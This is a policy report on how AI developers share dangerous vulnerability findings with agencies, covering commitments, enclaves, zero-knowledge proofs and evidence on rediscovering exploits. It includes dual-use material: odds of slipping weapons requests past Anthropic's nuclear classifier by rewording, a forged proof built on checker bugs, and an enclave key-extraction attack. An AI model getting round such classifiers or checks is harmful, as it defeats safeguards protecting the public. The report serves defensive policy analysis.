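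Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June 2026 and gave advance copies to the American government and industry partners. On July 28 it published the full method with demonstration code. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Designers and reviewers needed all the detail to judge the scheme, and an agency couldn't do any harm with its copy because nobody was using HAWK yet. HAWK is therefore a good precedent for testing security schemes before people adopt them, but it offers little guidance on the router, which thousands of offices already use.

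Anthropic also published the prompts for the AES attack and a record of the model's reasoning. The prompts mostly urged the model not to give up or settle for easy results. Publishing them was arguably a bigger decision than publishing the HAWK attack, because similar encouragement might help someone attack encryption that people actually use. But the prompts were so general that another team could easily have thought of them, and Anthropic wanted outside researchers to study what models can do in this field.

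In the same post, Anthropic asked how researchers should react if a model found a weakness with an immediate effect on deployed encryption. The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in December were less urgent, but they affected encryption in real use, and the companies consulted the government on "what to disclose and when". Coordinated disclosure works less well for encryption than for a router because thousands of organizations use the same encryption methods, so there is no single manufacturer to tell first. Involving the government early makes sense because it can press all of them to switch. But the NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, and an agency that spies on foreign communications could do the same. If the companies gave such an agency the mathematics as well as the warning, they may have helped it read foreign messages.

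Defenders have even less need for the method when a safe replacement is available. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, had found ways to use fewer resources to forge signatures made with 1024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys (work out the secret numbers behind them). Keys of 2,048 bits and longer remained secure. NIST had stopped approving 1024-bit keys for new government signatures after 2013, so network owners who still used them needed only to know that the keys had become weaker and to replace them.

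### When the manufacturer cannot make the repair

The argument that an agency seldom needs the exploit assumes that someone else will repair the flaw. One exception is a system the agency built itself, such as software for a classified network. Like any manufacturer, the agency should then get the flaw's location and a demonstration. These details would do little to help it attack others, unless its system shares code with a commercial product. The agency will often find such flaws itself, because AI developers rarely see classified software. An agency such as the NSA would then need the model and a good scaffold rather than an exploit from outside.

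An agency that only owns some of the affected routers may want to know whether the attack works with its own settings. It could test this by running the exploit, but the manufacturer can instead supply a scanner that checks for the faulty software and the settings that expose it. If the agency has an unusual configuration that a scanner might miss, it could send a copy of its settings to the manufacturer, which could run the exploit in its own laboratory. Some military network operators would refuse to send their settings to a company, so they have a better case for receiving the exploit.

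A manufacturer may also be slow, bankrupt or unwilling to support an old product. In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, removed malware from hundreds of American small-office routers that Chinese state hackers had taken over. Most were Cisco and Netgear models so old that the manufacturers no longer provided security updates. The FBI sent commands to the hackers' own malware, so it needed to understand the malware but not the flaw that had let the hackers in. The protection was temporary, because restarting a router could let them back in. The lasting remedy for unsupported routers is to replace them or take them off the internet, and an agency needs only the model names to recommend that.

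When a volunteer maintains free software, an agency with programmers could write the patch, but it would need the flaw's location and cause, and a demonstration of it. The AI developer could ask the agency to publish the patch by a fixed date, which would limit how long it could use the flaw for attacks. The agency might not agree, and a private security firm could often write the patch instead.

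The case for sharing more detail becomes much stronger once attacks have begun. Google has reported that an attacker used an exploit, probably developed with AI's help, for an unpatched flaw, the first such case it knows of. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google believes it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first. If the same happened with the router, defenders couldn't wait 90 days. They would want to recognize the attack in old logs, find out which offices had already lost control of their routers, and test temporary measures such as turning off a feature.

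An agency can do much of this with samples of the attackers' traffic and a list of the internet addresses they use. The agency may need the demonstration to test a temporary measure if the manufacturer can't do so quickly. Sharing the demonstration is also less risky by then, because at least one attacker already has an exploit, though the agency would still gain a means of attacking foreign routers. The developer can share the demonstration and withhold the prompts, which wouldn't help anyone remove an intruder.

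### Patches, detection rules and classifiers

For most defenders, a product built from the dangerous detail is more useful than the detail itself. The best example is a patch. Installing it protects a router from that attack, even if the network's owner never learns what was wrong. A skilled attacker can still find the flaw by comparing the old and new software, but by then owners can protect themselves.

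Detection rules protect people while they wait for a patch or decide when to install it. Since 2008, Microsoft's Active Protections Program has given security companies early information about flaws so that their products can detect attacks by the time a patch comes out. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for leaking confidential information from the program.

In August 2025, after a wave of attacks on its SharePoint software, Microsoft stopped giving demonstration code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. These countries include China, where companies have 48 hours to report. Those members now get a written description when the patch comes out. Much like a developer who worries about the NSA, Microsoft was concerned that someone with a real defensive job might have to pass the code to an agency that carries out attacks.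 Under the new policy, those members' customers may go without a good detection rule for longer.

AI developers use classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, to spot dangerous requests to their models. Anthropic built one for requests about nuclear weapons with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The agency knows which questions would help someone build a bomb, but much of what makes them dangerous is secret. Anthropic's staff can't see those secrets, though they know how people use Claude.

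Anthropic described the solution in August 2025. The US National Nuclear Security Administration wrote a list of signs that separate a worrying conversation from an ordinary one about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's technical staff could read. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on artificial conversations. The classifier caught 94.8% of the conversations about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic then began using it on real conversations with Claude.

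At a rate of 94.8%, the classifier still misses 5.2% of harmful requests. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 13 differently worded requests would have about an even chance (1 − 0.948¹³) of getting at least one past it, though the requests it caught would probably draw attention to the account. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, raised a more basic doubt in *Wired* that October, arguing that if a model was never trained on sensitive nuclear data, its failure to help with a bomb doesn't show that the agency's tests were thorough. That is a fair criticism of the tests of the model's knowledge, but the classifier could still be useful for a later model that knows more.

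In this case the government kept the dangerous knowledge and gave a company what it needed for defense. A developer could do the reverse with the router, giving an agency detection rules and keeping the exploit. The signs on the NNSA's list presumably reveal something about what its experts consider important, just as a detection rule can reveal a flaw, so both sides would have to check how much they were revealing. A classifier also protects only the models that run it, so it can't stop someone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

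### What AI companies exchange among themselves

If the flaw is in an AI model, the company that can repair the model needs the full detail. Its competitors often need it too, since a jailbreak that works on one model may work on others. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about flaws in AI models, including jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model; and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons or hacking.

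The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 confirmed that members had exchanged information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They also used the agreement to develop guidance and test questions for requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. The Forum set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. It gave no figures for how much members had shared or how many flaws they had repaired as a result, so outsiders can't judge how well the exchange works.

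The exchange did not include governments. The Forum planned to extend it first to other companies that build advanced models, and to create channels with governments "as needed". This arrangement suits jailbreaks, because the companies can block them without an agency's help. It is less suitable for the router flaw, because although the Forum's members could learn from one another that models can now find such flaws, neither the router's manufacturer nor the offices that use it belong to the exchange.

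### The clearinghouse ordered in June 2026

In an executive order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told the Treasury Department to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. Its job is to coordinate searches for software flaws to avoid duplicate work, find and confirm flaws itself, and help decide which to repair first and how to distribute the patches. Companies take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse resembles the coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues proposed, but it handles software flaws rather than dangerous abilities of AI models.

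The government launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate work on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, on July 14. The White House (2026) announced that the initiative had already begun to receive and prioritize reports. But the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and doesn't direct companies to fix flaws, so it can't solve the problem of a slow manufacturer by itself.

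Reports come in through VINCE, a platform that the CERT Coordination Center already used for coordinated disclosure. Software sorts the reports, then the center's analysts decide what to do with them. According to ExecutiveGov, CISA describes Gold Eagle as an additional channel and is continuing its existing disclosure program. Katie Moussouris, an expert on vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that the center lacked the money for enough analysts. Reports could wait weeks or months, according to the article. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

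Experts disagreed about whether the clearinghouse was worth having. Alex Stamos, security chief at the firm Corridor, saw no need for it and wanted the government to rebuild CISA instead. Moussouris thought it would be valuable if it confirmed reports before they reached the software's maintainers, removed duplicates and sent each fix to everyone affected. The router flaw would be a good test, because two manufacturers have it and may not know about each other. Dan Lorenc, head of the security company Chainguard, expected most people to keep reporting to the software's makers first and to use the clearinghouse when a flaw needed national coordination.

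A database of unrepaired flaws is also an obvious target for thieves. Moussouris pointed out that attackers could break into that one database instead of more than a thousand separate companies and projects. The clearinghouse can reduce this danger by asking for less detail. It needs the product and the flaw's location to remove duplicates. It also needs a demonstration to confirm the flaw, but it could delete the demonstration afterwards. It has no obvious use for an exploit that gives full control of the router, and even less use for the prompts that produced the exploit.

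According to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the order told the Treasury to consult the NSA's director in setting up the clearinghouse, and the Department of War, which includes the NSA, helps manage it. The NSA's involvement could help defenders, since the agency may know which flaws foreign hackers are looking for. But the order doesn't specifically ban using a reported flaw for attacks. A developer worried about this could send the demonstration directly to the two router manufacturers, then give the clearinghouse a short notice with the affected products, the severity score and the expected patch date. That is enough to warn network owners and plan the repair.

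## Proving a result while hiding how it was obtained

A clearinghouse that receives only a short notice about the router must trust the developer's claim that a working exploit exists. The developer can offer better evidence without handing over the exploit. It can use a hash commitment to show later that it had a particular document when it made the commitment. The developer and an agency can also run a test together in a secure computing environment without seeing each other's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof is the strongest option, because it can convince a stranger that a hidden program does what its owner claims.

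### Fixing a claim in time

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of letters and digits, called the file's fingerprint. Changing one comma gives a completely different fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody knows how to recover the file from its fingerprint or make a second file with the same fingerprint. To make a hash commitment, the developer publishes the fingerprint of its full router report and keeps the report secret. When the developer releases the report months later, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check whether it matches the published one.

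The file's contents have to be hard to guess. Suppose the developer hashed a single sentence naming the router that has the flaw. Someone could write that sentence for each of the 240 router types on the market, hash each version and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing it prevents this, and the developer can reveal the number along with the report.

Anthropic used commitments when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that they could describe very few of the flaws the model had found because more than 99% were still unpatched. For some of the others, they published 15 fingerprints of reports and exploits, whose targets included web browsers, a phone's lock screen and cryptography software. They promised to replace each fingerprint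 with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

In a footnote, Carlini and colleagues conceded that the files "could be empty". A network manager who read the post in April therefore had only Anthropic's word about the hidden flaws. The fingerprints mainly made it riskier for Anthropic to exaggerate, since it would later have to produce documents that matched. That helps in judging a developer's honesty over a year, but it doesn't help an agency decide what to do this week.

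Anthropic has since extended the practice to a public ledger. As of November 2, Anthropic (2026) listed 7,349 fingerprints, had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of 629 that had been patched. Each fingerprint is computed from a document that gives the flaw's location, a description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The public sees only the fingerprint and a date until Anthropic sends the maintainers its report. The ledger then shows the severity ratings, and it adds the software's name when the disclosure period ends. The document includes a fingerprint of the demonstration code instead of the code itself, so Anthropic can let others check the report without revealing the code.

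A dishonest developer could abuse commitments by making hundreds of them and revealing only the ones that turned out well. Anthropic's rules guard against this by keeping every fingerprint in the ledger and marking those that are withdrawn. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 245 withdrawn entries in September, compared with 202 fixed flaws. Some withdrawals may be harmless, since editing an entry's details also creates a new fingerprint and retires the old one.

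Garrity, who works for the security firm VulnCheck, also compared severity ratings. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The commitments stop Anthropic from quietly revising Claude's ratings after the maintainers disagree, but they can't make the ratings accurate.

The ledger's dates are weaker evidence than its fingerprints because they come from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic acknowledges that a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the fingerprint. Outsiders can be sure only that the document existed by the day they first saw its fingerprint, and by September Anthropic had updated the ledger just twice. The router's developer could avoid this problem by emailing the fingerprint to an agency on the day it finishes the report, and the agency couldn't do anything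 harmful with the fingerprint.

Commitments also need a date for opening them. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found ten undisclosed flaws past Anthropic's usual 90-day limit, though the company's policy allowed extensions and other exceptions. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the limit to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others, so outsiders should be able to check new commitments sooner.

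A developer can also combine commitments with redaction. It can hash each removed passage of the router report separately, with its own random number, and print the fingerprints in the gaps. When the developer later restores one passage, readers can check that its text hasn't changed, even if the other passages stay secret.

### Running a test that neither side can see

An agency may want to know now whether the model can break into routers with its own unusual settings. The developer doesn't want to hand over the model or the scaffold, and the agency doesn't want to reveal its settings. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to hide and R_E what the evaluator needs to know. Let P_E and R_M be the evaluator's secrets and the owner's needs.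 The problem is mutual when both overlaps contain something:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

An owner's secrets can include its model's weights, training methods and safeguard details. Evaluators may need some of these, and they also want to hide their test questions, because an owner that knew them could tailor its model to the test. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars contained software that recognized the official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position. Volkswagen might have found it harder to design that software if it had known less about the test.

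Outside evaluators usually access a model through a service that its owner runs, so the owner could record everything they ask. Some developers offer certain customers a setting that keeps no data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubted that evaluators could verify that nothing was kept.

A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip, could protect both sides. It encrypts the data it processes, so even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read it. Before anyone sends in a secret, the chip produces a signed fingerprint of the program it is running, a step called remote attestation. Both sides check this fingerprint against that of the program they agreed on. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), from a meeting on verifying claims about AI, notes that modern processors and some AI chips already have such features.

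In the router case, the agency would send in a copy of the router's software with its own settings, and the developer would send in the model and the scaffold. The enclave would run 20 attacks on a simulated router, release the number of successes and delete everything else. This would suit the military network operators who won't send their settings to a company.

An agency could hide a recorder in its copy of the router's software to capture the exploit, so the enclave must release nothing except the count. If the agency could repeat the test as often as it likes, it could also learn from the count by switching off one router feature at a time and seeing when the attacks stop working. That would show it where to look for the flaw, so the developer should agree to only a few runs.

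The technology is also immature. A pilot that Bucknall and colleagues describe could run only standard sets of test questions, and it revealed the model's internal design to the evaluator, though not its weights. Enclaves are also vulnerable to people with physical access to the computer. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD server chips using less than $1,000 of equipment attached to the memory. An intelligence agency could do at least as well, so a developer shouldn't let the agency keep the computer in its building.

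A trusted intermediary could do the same job without special chips by seeing both sides' secrets and reporting only the result. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers would have to give up some control and that the intermediary would have to be trustworthy and unbiased. Finding one that both an AI company and a spy agency trust could take longer than building the enclave.

### How a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone

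Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a color-blind friend doubts that they differ. Your friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether they swapped. If the balls were the same color, you could only guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million (1/2²⁰). After 20 correct answers, your friend has good reason to believe you but still doesn't know which ball is red.

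Cryptographers can do something similar for computer programs. The prover runs a public checking program on a secret input and publishes a short proof that the program ran correctly and accepted the input. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the secret.

Google published the most prominent proof of this kind in March 2026. The proof concerns quantum attacks on encryption, not the abilities of an AI model, but Google faced much the same choice as the router's developer. It wanted people to believe its warning without learning how to carry out the attack.

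### Google's warning about elliptic curves

The owner of a bitcoin holds a secret number, called a private key, and a public key calculated from it. Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve cryptography, so ordinary computers would take far too long to work out the private key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer could do it with a method that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994, but nobody has built one that large. How soon people need to replace this cryptography depends partly on how large the computer would have to be.

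In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of two circuits, or sequences of quantum operations, that they had designed to break a 256-bit elliptic curve key. They measured size in logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long an attack takes. One circuit needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. The other needs more qubits, at most 1,450, but at most 70 million gates.

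Either circuit would run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate. Physical qubits are the error-prone hardware units that make up logical qubits. A computer that had done part of the calculation beforehand could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to intercept a payment in that time.

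Google's team had previously published its attack circuits in full, including those for RSA, another common type of encryption. Babbush and colleagues withheld the new circuits because hostile groups might use them. They still wanted to publish the size of the attack, since people who overestimated it might put off replacing their encryption. But they worried that a figure without evidence would look unscientific and could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies even if it was wrong.

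*Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) says that Google consulted the American government before publishing. The announcement doesn't name an agency or say whether officials saw the circuits. If they did, Google withheld the circuits from the public but showed them to a government that breaks other countries' codes.

### What Google proved

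The attack consists mostly of 28 repetitions of an operation called point addition, which combines two points on the curve. Google proved its claim only for this operation. Its circuits for one point addition use at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, or 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates. A standard technique adds 16 qubits and 3 × 2¹⁶ gates, so the gates for the whole attack come to roughly:

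(2,700,000 + 3 × 2¹⁶) × 28 ≈ 81 million

(2,100,000 + 3 × 2¹⁶) × 28 ≈ 64 million

Both totals are below the published limits of 90 and 70 million, and the qubit counts of 1,191 and 1,441 are also below their published limits. Readers have to accept that the standard technique works, but other researchers had already published it.

Google wrote a checking program that takes a secret circuit as its input. The program computes the circuit's fingerprint, a hash that commits Google to that circuit and becomes part of the proof. It then generates 9,024 test inputs, simulates the circuit on each of them and compares the results with correct point additions. It also checks that the circuit stays within the stated limits on qubits and gates. An ordinary computer can do this because Google used a restricted type of circuit that is easy to simulate. Google ran the program in software that produces a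 zero-knowledge proof of each run, and published the program, the fingerprints and the proofs.

### Why 9,024 samples are persuasive

Point addition has far more possible inputs than anyone could test. But if a circuit gave the wrong answer on one input in 1,000, its chance of passing 9,024 random tests would be:

0.999⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.00012, or about 0.01%

This calculation fails if the prover can choose the inputs, because a dishonest prover would pick 9,024 that work. Google's program therefore generates the inputs from the circuit. Even a small change to the circuit produces a new and unpredictable set.

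A cheat could still make a trivial change to a faulty circuit, see whether it passes and, if not, make another. With a 0.012% chance each time, this would take about 8,300 tries on average, which is well within a computer's reach. Babbush and colleagues accordingly claimed only that their circuits are right on at least 99% of inputs. A circuit that is wrong more often than that has almost no chance of passing:

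0.99⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³⁰

Cheating would take about 2¹³⁰ tries, more than any computer could make. An attack that handles 99% of inputs correctly is good enough, because it would fail at most 1% of the time and the attacker could then run it again.

An agency that dealt directly with a prover could get stronger evidence from the same number of tests. It would ask for the circuit's fingerprint first, then choose the test inputs at random. The prover would have only one try, so even the nearly correct circuit's 0.01% chance of passing would be reassuringly low.

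The proof did reveal a little about Google's method. Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that readers could infer the general type of circuit they had used and their standard way of grouping the point additions. Neither choice would have surprised an expert. They also noted the irony that the proof itself relies on elliptic curves, so someone with a large quantum computer could forge such a proof.

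### A forgery through the checking program

In April 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that seemed to beat both of Google's. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes a supposed circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Google's original checking program accepted it, but Trail of Bits had exploited two bugs in that program and had not made a breakthrough in quantum computing.

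The program looked up each operation's code number twice, once to count the operation and once to carry it out. It didn't check that the number was valid. With certain invalid numbers, it skipped the count but still carried out the operation, so it reported none of the roughly 6 million Toffoli gates in the forged circuit. The other bug let a single qubit serve as both the input and the output of an operation. This erased the qubit's contents, which a real quantum circuit can't do so easily, and made a small circuit much easier to design.

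A count of zero is absurd and would have made an expert suspicious. But the method could produce any count, so a fraudster could have claimed a believable 2 million. The cryptography worked as intended, because the proof correctly showed that the program had accepted a secret input. Readers had also wrongly assumed that the program would accept only genuine circuits.

Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims. Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. It found the bugs only because Google had published its program with good instructions. An agency that receives such a proof should therefore insist on seeing the checking program and pay someone to attack it.

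### Two months of secrecy

At the start of June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published circuits about as good as Google's, with full details. The circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) need slightly more qubits than Google's but about 11% fewer gates. Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, counted 63 days between Google's publication and Schrottenloher's. By September an open challenge had produced a circuit below Google's figures for both qubits and gates, according to *ECDSA.Fail* (2026). The groups count resources in slightly different ways, so small differences mean little.

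| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Trail of Bits (forged) | 1,164 | 0 |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| *ECDSA.Fail* | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

Craig Gidney, who found Google's improvement, had not expected the secret to last the year. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he says the main reason it did not last is that Google had already published the key idea. The most resource-intensive part of a point addition is a multiplication, and a few months earlier, in a paper about a different quantum algorithm, Gidney's team had described a more compact way to do it. Schrottenloher read the team's earlier papers and combined the ideas.

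Gidney gives three more reasons to expect such secrets to fail. Announcing a hidden solution draws attention to the problem, and quantum computing is such a small field that the number of people working on a problem could easily grow a hundredfold. People also find a problem easier once they know it has a solution. Finally, a proof identifies someone who knows the secret and could be forced to reveal it. Gidney judges the benefits of the approach negligible and concludes, "We should just publish openly."

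Gidney's account carries weight because he co-authored the withheld work and his account goes against the team's original decision. But it describes a single case, in which the hidden idea was already half public and others were close to finding it. A Chinese team published a related method within days of Google's announcement, and Trail of Bits drew on it for the forgery. A method with no published parts might have stayed secret longer. This case doesn't settle the wider question of how much a result published without its method helps others find one.

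Two months of secrecy did little to protect elliptic-curve encryption, because replacing it takes years. Two months could be enough for a router if the manufacturer releases a patch within 30 days, since owners would have another month to install it before anyone reproduced the exploit. Even then, Trail of Bits is right that a proof can't replace eventual disclosure, because defenders use the technical details to recognize attacks.

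Before publishing a proof, the router's developer should check whether its own papers already describe the scaffold or the most important prompts. It should also consider that a proof would confirm to the NSA and foreign spies that the developer has a working exploit. The NSA might then ask for the exploit, and the spies might hack the developer to get it.

### Which claims about an AI model can be proved

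Zero-knowledge proofs work when a program can check the hidden object, as it could in principle with the router exploit. The developer could write a simulator that runs the router's built-in software, feed in the secret exploit and prove that an administrator session opened without a password. An agency or clearinghouse could then be confident that the flaw was real without holding the demonstration it would otherwise need.

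Such a proof would take a lot of work because the software has to prove every step the simulated router takes, and a router runs far more varied code than one point addition. Babbush and colleagues noted that earlier research on proving software flaws this way had used previously reported flaws. The simulator would also have to match the real router closely, because an exploit that depended on a bug in the simulator would pass the check but fail on every real router.

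The proof would show that the exploit works but not that the AI model wrote it, since a skilled employee could have written it. To show that the model did, the developer would need provable inference, a technique for proving that a particular model produced a particular response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve, with which a company commits to a model and then proves that the model generated each answer. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) had described the best such proofs as thousands of times slower than running a model normally. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much computation as running a model normally.

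If costs rose in proportion, proving a $3,000 attempt on the router would cost $210,000 to $285,000, and proving all 20 attempts would cost $4.2 million to $5.7 million. The developer could save money by proving just one success. The proof would also have to cover the prompt, because a model given the finished exploit there could repeat it. The developer could keep the prompt secret and still prove that it was shorter than the exploit, but a short prompt can contain a decisive hint.

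A success rate is harder to prove than a single success, because a developer that wanted to look impressive could make 200 attempts and prove the results of only 20 favorable ones. To prevent this, the developer could first commit to the model and the prompts. The agency would then choose the random numbers that determine how the model words its answers in each of 20 attempts, and the developer would have to account for all 20. This would be similar to the agency choosing test inputs for a quantum circuit.

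No such method can prove that a model can't take over the router. The developer could prove that 20 attempts failed, but a checking program can't test attempts nobody made. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could also choose poor prompts on purpose.

These proofs can't establish that a model helps a novice build a weapon, because the evidence comes from studies of human volunteers. The developer can commit to its study plan beforehand, so it can't change the definition of success afterwards. It can also prove that it calculated the result correctly from a secret set of scores. But no program can check that the volunteers were novices, that nobody helped them or that a laboratory protocol would have worked. An agency that doubts the result would have to send its own experts to watch the study or read the protocols, and those experts would learn some of what the developer wanted to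 hide.

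## How far a conclusion helps others rediscover the method

Even a flawless zero-knowledge proof reveals that the hidden method exists, and readers who know that may try to work it out. A developer that withholds its exploit and prompts therefore needs to estimate how long they will stay secret once an agency has read the conclusion.

### What a searcher learns from a conclusion

A conclusion shows that success is possible, which makes a search worth starting. It may also reveal where to look. Searchers can use it to recognize the right flaw when they find it, so they know whether to stop or keep looking.

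Knowing where to look can save a lot of money. Suppose the router's built-in software has 10,000 components, one of them contains the flaw, and checking a component costs $50. Someone who checks them in random order will find the flaw about halfway through on average:

(10,000 + 1) / 2 × $50 ≈ $250,000

If the developer's report narrows the field to 200 components, the average cost falls to:

(200 + 1) / 2 × $50 ≈ $5,000

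The report has removed 98% of the cost without describing the flaw at all.

Both figures assume that the searcher already knows there is a flaw. Before reading the report, an agency might have thought there was only a 10% chance of one. Nine times in ten it would spend $500,000 checking everything and find nothing, so an average search would cost:

0.9 × $500,000 + 0.1 × $250,000 = $475,000

Because only one search in ten succeeds, each flaw found costs an average of $4.75 million. Knowing that this router has a flaw cuts that cost by a factor of 19, to $250,000, even if the flaw's location remains secret. An agency might then start a search that it would never have started at the original cost.

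Knowing when to stop matters because checks can miss the flaw. If each check has only a 50% chance of spotting it, an agency that started with a 10% suspicion and checked all 10,000 components without finding it would now put the chance that it exists at about 5%, and would probably give up. An agency that had read the report would know the flaw was still there and search again. It would spend about $750,000 on average, or $15,000 if the report had narrowed the field to 200 components. Knowing how much effort the developer needed helps in the same way. If the developer has said that a success costs about $8,600, a searcher who has spent $5,000 knows it is too early to quit.

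### Early experiments with patches and descriptions

Most of the evidence on rediscovery concerns software flaws, because researchers can give a program a patch or a public description of a flaw and count how often it finds the attack method. A patch reveals more than most conclusions because it shows which code the manufacturer changed.

In 2008 Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, built software that compared the old and patched versions of five Microsoft programs. It produced exploits for all five old versions, usually within minutes and once in under 30 seconds. It took up to a day for about 80% of computers to check for a new Windows patch, so an attacker who received the patch first could in theory attack many of the others before they updated. The researchers concluded that defenders should assume anyone with a patch also has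 an exploit.

That conclusion depends on a broad definition of "exploit". Brumley and colleagues counted any input that made the program break a safety rule, even if it only crashed the program. Errata Security's blog post *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that the software automated one of the many steps towards a working attack, and only in certain cases. The objection was fair at the time, because people still had to do the remaining steps by hand.

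AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act on the results, have since taken over more of those steps. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, gave a GPT-4 agent five tries at each of 15 real flaws. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) at least once when it could read the flaw's public description, but only one (7%) when it couldn't. The sample was small, but the 95% confidence intervals, roughly 62% to 96% and 1% to 30%, don't overlap. With the description, 40% of all tries succeeded, at an average cost of $8.80 per success.

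The description seems to have helped the agent exploit flaws as well as find them. Without it, the agent still identified the right flaw in five cases but could exploit only one of those. Nine weaker models given the descriptions exploited nothing, so a conclusion is of little use to someone who lacks the skill to apply it.

Fang and colleagues withheld their prompt from the public for ethical reasons, as the router's developer might. But they reported that their agent took only 91 lines of code. A reader who wanted to build a similar agent could learn from this that it didn't need an elaborate scaffold.

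### Results from 2025 and 2026

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger set of 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects. The agent had to produce an input that crashed the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one. An agent using GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the flaws when given only the source code. Adding a short description, typically 24 words long, nearly tripled the rate to about 9.4%. The rate rose further when the agent also received the flaw's location or the patch. Newer models would do far better at every level, but the comparison shows that even a short description can greatly improve a searcher's chances.

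The 3.5% understates what an attacker could do without a hint. Wang and colleagues counted a success only if the agent triggered the intended flaw, but an attacker could use any serious flaw. Their agents also found 34 previously unreported flaws, some while trying to reproduce a different one. A warning that draws searchers to one part of the router's software could therefore lead them to other flaws nearby, which the developer never found and the manufacturer isn't repairing.

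The best recent evidence on cost comes from the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on most servers and many phones. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 100 kernel flaws that people had previously exploited and gave an agent only the patch for each, including the programmers' note explaining the change. The agent had no internet access. With the stronger of two OpenAI models, it reproduced 56% of the flaws, at an average of $4 and 19 minutes per attempt, or about $7 per flaw reproduced. With the weaker model, it reproduced 47%. Rerunning the failed cases with the stronger model raised that model's total to 64%. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report, according to a survey that Wang and colleagues cite.

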